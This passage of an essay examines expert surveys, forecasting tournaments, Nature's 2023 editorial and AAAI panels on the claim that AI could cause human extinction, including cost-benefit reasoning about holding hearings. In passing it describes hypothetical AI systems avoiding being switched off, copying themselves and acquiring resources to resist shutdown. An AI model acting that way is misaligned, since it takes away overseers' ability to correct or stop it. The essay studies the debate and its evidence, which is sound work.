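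A different change of wording had a far larger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in" some number. Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. In AI Impacts' defence of the survey, Grace replies that researchers had seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. She is probably right that respondents did not write 5% by mistake. But if examples and a new answer format can change people's answers that much, many of them probably had no settled number in mind.

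It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. Grace concedes that some were thinking of permanent disempowerment or another terrible outcome, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. An organiser who announces that "the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore going beyond the data.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered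 the title question with "our survey suggests not".

That conclusion is too strong. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The team also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, named by another 4%, although loss of control is the usual route to extinction in these arguments. The result does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, and a conference that gave it most of the sessions on AI's risks would misrepresent their views.

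More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This is compatible with the 3% and the 5%, because a person can think a disaster unlikely, worry more about something else and still want companies to slow down.

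### Who answered, and who was asked?

About 15% of the researchers Grace contacted took part. If those who feared AI were more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate the field's concern. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and by offering about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions.

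Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject, and their median was also 5%. This largely rules out the idea that committed activists produced the headline number. It doesn't show what the other 85% think, and some of them may have ignored the survey because they consider such forecasts worthless.

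The London survey is more exposed to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from only about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts compares that 4% with its own 15%, which is slightly unfair because the 15% includes anyone who answered a single question. Even on a fairer comparison, Grace's survey got responses from about twice the share of the people it invited.

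O'Donovan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if working on AI gave them a special ability to predict its consequences. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but she thinks they were worth collecting because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey refuted that claim, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular probability.

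Every other group of experts has a weakness too. People who build AI systems know how they work, but many have careers or shares that depend on AI's success. Safety researchers are the most familiar with the arguments that AI could cause extinction, but they often chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing. Professional forecasters have a record that others can check, though not on anything like extinction. The choice of group matters because, as Kauk notes, forecasters' and specialists' estimates have differed about tenfold.

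Dividing the question by expertise may help. Engineers can say whether present methods are likely to produce systems that outperform people, and safety researchers can say how well anyone can control them. People who study governments are the ones to ask whether governments would react in time to early accidents, and few of them publish at AI conferences.

### Three ways to fill four chairs

Suppose a programme committee accepts the 2023 survey respondents as its experts and wants a panel of four that represents them fairly. The survey supports at least three rules for choosing the panel.

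| Rule | Result in the 2023 survey | Who gets the four chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the share who gave at least a 10% chance | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | Two people at 10% or more and two below it |
| Follow the median estimate | 5% on the main question | Four people who all say about 5% |
| Follow the share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority | About 70% | Three people who want this and one who doesn't |

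Each rule is defensible, but they lead to quite different events. The 10% rule produces an evenly matched debate. The median rule produces a calm conversation without Hinton, LeCun or Soares. The priority rule makes the field look alarmed, although all three speakers in the majority might put the chance of extinction at 1% and simply think safety research is underfunded.

The 10% rule's threshold is also arbitrary. At 20%, only about one respondent in four would be above it, so the worried side would get one chair. At 5%, it would get at least two. A committee member who knew the survey well could choose the threshold that produced the panel he wanted and truthfully describe the result as proportionate. If he wanted no one on the panel who was worried about extinction, he could switch to the London survey, where 3% of four chairs rounds to none.

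It would be better to invite one speaker from each quarter of the distribution of estimates: one at or near zero, one a little below 5%, one at perhaps 10%, and one well above 20%. Schmid's mock debates suggest that the choice of speakers alone would not convey the spread of views, so the moderator should also ask all four to state their estimates and explain how common each view is.

### What Field's experts knew, and what they read

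In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) set out to learn why experts disagree so much and whether a good argument could change their minds. He invited 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and at most about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

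Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and just 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) By contrast, nearly everyone knew the standard methods of machine learning.

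People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

That may be true of some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And a sceptic might not know the term because he looked at the subject briefly and found it unconvincing.

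Field sorts experts into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. But many people in his own survey don't fit neatly into either. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, and a debate between two camps would leave that position out.

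Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, a well-known essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

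Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not distinguish the shift from chance, and even the most dramatic reading had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant criticised a writer for extrapolating "naively from a graph", and another saw no evidence, only "dramatic narrativization".

Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each one, so the study could have detected a large effect but not a modest one. Five minutes of reading would also be unlikely to change many experts' minds about their own subject. An hour of argument at Harvard hardly changed the views of the ten self-described experts whom Kestin and Soares surveyed. Both groups were small, and neither had much chance to respond to the arguments.

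### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave experts much longer. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants (Karger and colleagues, 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). Eighty were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later with the two groups mixed. The institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

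After four months of discussion, the median AI specialist thought the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster thought it was 0.38%. The discussion had done little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. *Expert Opinion*, an online summary, gives the AI figures as 6% and 1%, but those were the medians for extinction from any cause.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more badly. This is a reason to trust them less on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to consider extinction very unlikely.

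Perhaps the participants had been too busy or too unfamiliar with AI to take in the arguments. In 2023 the institute therefore recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an eight-week exchange devoted to the subject. Both groups read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for future events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports the results.

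| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group came down. The sceptics moved by two chances in ten thousand.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. The two sides also disagreed little about the next few years. The most useful test proposed was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

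The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried participant). The sceptics put the chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected change to come slowly enough for people to adapt, as LeCun does.

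The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they started from how rarely such things happen. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. More facts about AI cannot settle this disagreement, which resembles the question of how a scientific society should weigh a false alarm against a missed warning.

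### If AI moves faster

The Forecasting Research Institute's latest forecasts also suggest that experts' estimates of the risk depend on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the institute asked a different panel about the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI improves slowly and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

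These figures are for something short of extinction, so they can't be compared with the 5% from 2023 to show a trend. But they suggest that two experts may give very different estimates because they expect different things of the next four years, and those expectations will be tested. This seems to conflict with the 2023 exchange, in which near-term events seemed unlikely to change views much. The most likely explanation is that the institute chose those 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, while the median member of a large panel has less of a position to defend. People also find it easier to say they would change their minds than to do so.

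In the 2026 forecasts, superforecasters also thought AI was likely to cause serious harm. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62%. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters like these to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A panel on extinction would do better to discuss whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time than whether AI is dangerous.

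### What is a debate for, if nobody changes sides?

Twenty-two well-informed people argued for eight weeks and ended up nearly where they began, so a ninety-minute debate is unlikely to produce agreement. An organiser who promises to settle the question will probably disappoint people. Judging a session by whether the speakers changed their positions may also reward the wrong thing, because a speaker can give way out of politeness or tiredness.

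Scientific debates rarely change the minds of the people who take part, and that isn't usually their purpose. Brady still believed in his predicted earthquake when he left the hearing in Golden, but the council's questions had exposed a contradiction in his theory. The 2023 exchange similarly clarified a whole dispute by ruling out two reasonable explanations for why its participants disagreed. The sceptics did not doubt that AI would eventually surpass humans, and the worried group had no knowledge about the next few years that the sceptics lacked.

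The results also come from people who already had firm views. Most of Field's respondents barely knew one of the central ideas in the case for extinction, so for many AI researchers, a good session would be their first proper encounter with the argument and the replies to it. Nobody has tested how much such a session would change their estimates, or in which direction.

A fair objection to the usual format, though, is that two speakers who disagree about the burden of proof can spend an evening arguing about the latest AI system without discovering that disagreement. The participants in the 2023 exchange needed weeks to find theirs. A moderator who has read the report could ask about the burden of proof in the first ten minutes.

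## Nature's 2023 editorial against AI doomsday talk, and the replies

In June 2023, about a month after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the journal *Nature* took a side in the argument about the burden of proof with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An editorial is a kind of official statement by the journal. Two researchers soon replied that the editors could not know enough to be so dismissive.

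### What the editors objected to

The editors thought talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editors' two main reasons. The first was that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, and that this race brings companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them, and makes war more dangerous by producing new weapons. The second was that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion and left other people out.

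The editors endorsed a view that several academics already held, and said they had spoken to some of them. That same month the computer scientist Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then started warning about it. The complaint is still common. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

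In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues looked at investment and policy. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Talk of catastrophe inspired the vetoed bill, which would have regulated AI companies, so it is hard to argue that such talk protects them from regulation.

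This evidence consists of a few examples, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. But Brauner and Chan argued in their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

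The complaint about who gets heard is harder to dismiss. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. That is true, but people already harmed by AI systems may still have had little say. A programme committee can address this complaint by inviting different speakers, without dropping the subject.

*Nature* had treated the claim more respectfully in April 2016, when its editorial *Anticipating artificial intelligence* described machines improving themselves beyond human control as an "extreme scenario, which cannot be discounted". BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that the editors were defending Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, whom a technology think tank had mocked with a "Luddite award". Even then the editors pointed to more immediate risks, so by 2023 their tone had changed more than their priorities.

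In October 2023, *Nature* printed *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*, a one-page item by two of its critics, Price and Connelly (2023). This gave the other side a platform, though a much smaller one than the journal's own editorial had.

### Price's rule and the *Challenger* launch

Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, had already written a longer reply in July, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price expanded it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), published in a Royal Society journal. Both had a professional interest in the subject, since Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director.

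Price starts from the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people follow this rule in any hazardous activity. He wanted a slogan for it as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and proposed "big bang, low bar".

He takes part of his argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists have the same responsibility as everyone else to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that society should not excuse them from it. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is far worse than doing an unnecessary test. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Someone equally unsure in both cases should therefore lean towards treating the patient and acquitting the defendant.

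Price concludes that setting aside a warning about extinction carries a much heavier burden of proof than examining it. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet that burden. They nevertheless accused scientists such as Stuart Russell of fearmongering, which Price calls "little short of reckless".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers of a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled their engineers after a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" NASA's management said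 it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price admits the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built yet. NASA also had a procedure for weighing warnings, even though that procedure failed. Price thinks that until the AI field has a similar procedure, influential journals and academies must take on some of the responsibility.

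A bigger problem is that people remember *Challenger* because the warning was right. Engineers have presumably also asked for delays before launches that would have gone well, but people don't tell stories about those. Anyone deciding how much to trust such warnings needs to count both kinds. Brian Brady also warned of a catastrophic earthquake, and people in Lima spent months fearing it, but it never came.

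Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the risk of extinction that people should accept from AI. If there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. But deciding how much risk to accept is different from deciding whether to listen to a warning. Passengers also accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, so an acceptable limit for AI would depend partly on its benefits.

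### When is a hearing worth what it costs?

Price's rule doesn't mention the cost of paying attention, and a society with one free slot has to consider it. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, *h* the chance that a hearing would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the hearing, including any harm from a false alarm. The hearing is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *h* > *C*

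Suppose a two-day hearing costs $200,000, and a health charity could have saved 40 lives with that money. The table applies the rule to the AI extinction claim and to Iben Browning's earthquake prediction. The probabilities are estimates from experts or forecasters, and the other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | AI extinction | New Madrid earthquake, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability (*p*)** | 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 1 in 60,000, the normal chance over two days |
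| **Loss (*L*)** | 8 billion deaths | 3,000 deaths |
| **Chance that a hearing prevents it (*h*)** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| **Expected lives saved** | 304 | 0.005 |
| **Cost (*C*)** | 40 lives | 40 lives |
| **Worth holding?** | Yes | No |

With the AI specialists' median estimate of 3%, the expected benefit rises to 2,400 lives. The specialists and the superforecasters argued for months without agreeing on the risk, but on these assumptions both should support a hearing, since it would be worth holding at any probability above 1 in 2,000.

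Nobody knows *h*. If the chance that a hearing prevents extinction is 1 in 10 million, the expected benefit falls to about 3 lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 24 on the specialists', and the hearing is no longer worth holding. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could reasonably refuse to hold another panel about it because they expect it to change nothing.

A hearing could also make things worse. *Nature*'s editors believed that doomsday talk encourages an arms race. If they were right, *h* could be negative, and the size of the possible disaster would count against holding the hearing. Price's rule does not cover this case, because it assumes that attention helps. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk increases investment, but organisers would still need to consider how companies and governments might respond.

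The result for New Madrid supports the earthquake council's first decision to ignore Browning. But the inequality includes only the benefit of a hearing if the danger is real, so it undervalues a hearing on a false claim that has frightened many people, as Browning's had by the autumn.

### When the experts say there is no risk

A committee could also avoid the hearing by finding an expert who says that *p* is practically zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that shouldn't end the matter. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has shown only that the risk is tiny if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the event that the safety argument is sound, and ¬*A* the event that it is flawed. Then

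P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens.

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

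They apply this to two particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

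This answer was incomplete, because a clump made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving too fast to do much damage, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay and grow. An influential 1999 paper addressed this by estimating how many clumps would form in space, slow down and end up inside new stars, which they would then destroy. It put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year the collider ran. But the argument took about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

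In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another gap in its safety case that the experts had missed. People can only ever observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the collider was apparently safe.

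Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, was more troubled by how Brookhaven handled another error. The laboratory's original safety report discussed the risk badly, and the physicists who wrote it later revised it. Kent accepted the revision as science, but the American government had partly relied on the first version when it approved the experiments, and the laboratory had used it to reassure the public. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again or told the press that the safety case had changed.

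People later feared that the Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists gave three arguments against this. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If such black holes lost their charge too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues thought this approach much safer than a single chain of reasoning, because each argument applies if the one before it fails. They still wanted a further assessment by people from outside physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that CERN had used its own people.

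One weakness of the formula is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't usually make the bridge fall down. If the chance of catastrophe after a mistake is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction hardly matters. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but not a way to calculate a better one.

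Even so, it shows that Yann LeCun's "zero concerns" would settle little for a committee. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that he is wrong about gradual progress and, if he is, a 1 in 20 chance of extinction. The risk is then at least 0.25%, five times the level that justified holding the imaginary hearing. The same reasoning counts against near-certainty of extinction because, as Ord and colleagues note, doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates.

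### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities can justify a hearing, it may be impossible to turn anyone away. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story by Bostrom in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

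The inequality has the same weakness. Suppose a stranger writes to a scientific society to say that a new phone network will destroy the Earth, and the committee puts the chance at one in a trillion. With 8 billion lives at stake and the earlier value of *h*, the expected benefit of a hearing is less than a millionth of a life. The stranger then adds that the disaster would prevent the births of 100 billion billion future people. The expected benefit rises to 1,000 lives, so by the inequality the committee should hold the hearing, even though the stranger has supplied no new evidence.

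Price answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. He is right about AI, since even the superforecasters' median is about 1 in 260. But his rule still has no clear limit for other risks. Expertise is a useful filter, but Brady, whom *Nature* itself had published, would have passed it.

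Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil in case it destroyed the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The same reasoning applies to the phone network. A committee can therefore ask for a mechanism before it considers how many people might die. That would exclude the stranger, but not everyone with a bad theory. Brady had what looked like a mechanism, and it took a hearing to expose the contradiction in it.

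### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

Price's second answer depends on the estimates for AI being meaningful, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they mean very little. They say a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a model, as an astronomer uses physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has such a model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

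A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She would call a one-in-a-million danger a 1% danger, yet be almost exactly right about everything else. Reliably showing that she was the worse forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. So we can't tell from the superforecasters' success with elections and wars whether their 0.38% is far too high.

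Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise said that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Price would partly agree, but he argues that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Challenger*'s engineers, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the burden of proof is unequal, but they put it on the other side. They say that anyone who wants a government to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must justify the probability behind the policy. Their standard is closer to Douglas's criminal court than to her emergency room. Their view conflicts with Price's less than it seems to, because restricting AI imposes far more on people than listening to someone talk about it does. They don't object to forecasting extinction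 as an academic activity.

They are less careful about their own conclusion. They say restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but leave the argument for a later essay. One reader commented that it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still affects the case for a hearing. The imaginary hearing was worth holding if the risk was above 1 in 2,000. A committee member who thinks the risk is one in a million would vote against it, and nobody could point to a track record to show that he is wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain the evidence behind their numbers, and the purpose of a hearing is to question people about their evidence. If the estimates are unreliable mainly because nobody has examined the reasons for them, the case for a hearing is stronger.

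### Listening is not believing

A committee can put the chance of extinction at 0.38% and still think the claim deserves two days of its time. Meeting Price's low bar is a reason to examine a claim, not to believe it. He has followed cold fusion in much the same spirit, as he explains in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022). Most physicists have long rejected this 1989 claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature, but Price considers it a fascinating case of maverick science.

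In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told *WIRED* that AI's developers think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) thinks this is worth investigating but worries that people will drop the "could" and repeat the date. A date makes the claim much stronger. Supporting it requires showing that dangerous systems will exist by 2030, that companies will deploy them by then, that the safeguards will fail and that everyone will die. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, sees no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science.

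The difference is also a problem for the host, because the audience can't tell why the committee invited a speaker unless the committee explains its reason. If an invitation is evidence that the speaker is credible, as Levy argues, the audience will assume that the organisers found the claim fairly likely. But a committee that used Price's rule may have thought the claim very unlikely and invited the speaker only because so much was at stake.

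*Nature*'s editors made the opposite mistake. They could have written that they thought extinction unlikely, that present harms deserved more attention, and that the journal would still publish good research on the risk. Price could have disputed their estimate, but he would have had little reason to call them reckless.

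## How AI societies and conferences have handled the extinction claim

In 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI researchers, advised people to worry less about runaway machines and more about nearer problems, after a panel of its members had spent several months on the question. *Nature*'s editors later gave similar advice.

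### Two days at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Under the terms of reference AAAI published, members were to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. The chairs described all 25 as leading AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known of the futurists whose predictions the group assessed, was not a member. Nineteen of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

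*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report from that August, summarised the panel's findings. One group of members looked at near-term problems, such as privacy and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to write better malware. Another looked at law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system does damage. A third looked at the public's fears, including the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves.

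The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Members still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely one was. The third group also proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

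In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman described members' scepticism without giving that rationale. They came closest to a reason when they contrasted their meeting with the biologists' meeting in 1975. Genetic engineering was moving fast then, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a fair reason not to hurry, but only while it lasts, and Horvitz and Selman did not say what would make the panel reconsider.

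The panel's attempt to reassure people began badly. On 15 July 2009 its members presented their findings at a large AI conference in Pasadena, in an hour-long session that IJCAI (2009) listed as an invited panel. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and all six speakers had served under them. Ten days later, before the interim report was out, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded. When a society studies a frightening claim to calm people, it may mostly show them that experts think the claim is worth studying.

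In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". He wrote that about five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running Stanford University project of that name, a series of studies, back to the panel.

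The AAAI panel's scepticism was reasonable for its time, and its warning about malware has held up, but its method was weaker. Brian Brady could answer the earthquake experts who doubted him, whereas the panel's members assessed the risk of losing control of AI from written sources and discussion among themselves. They had no way to hear a good reply to their doubts from someone who believed the claim.

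### Sixteen years later, a survey

In March 2025 the AAAI published a much broader assessment. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), Francesca Rossi, the AAAI's outgoing president, chaired a panel of 24 experienced researchers who covered 17 topics. The assessment included one chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

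This time the panel also surveyed the wider community. AAAI (2025) reported 475 responses, 67% from people whose main affiliation was academic and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. The safety researcher Teun van der Weij reported in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

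Neither question was about extinction, though a sceptic could quote the first figure and a worried researcher the second. A respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI but expect another method to do it, or could want acceptable risks because of biased hiring software. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, before nearly two years of rapid progress. Still, readers can see from the percentages that about a quarter of respondents did not share the majority's doubts about scaling, whereas readers in 2009 learned only that there was "overall skepticism".

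### A place for arguments without results

The extinction claim is hard to present at a conference because most conference papers report new results, and nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a track for position papers in 2024, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) followed a year later (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*).

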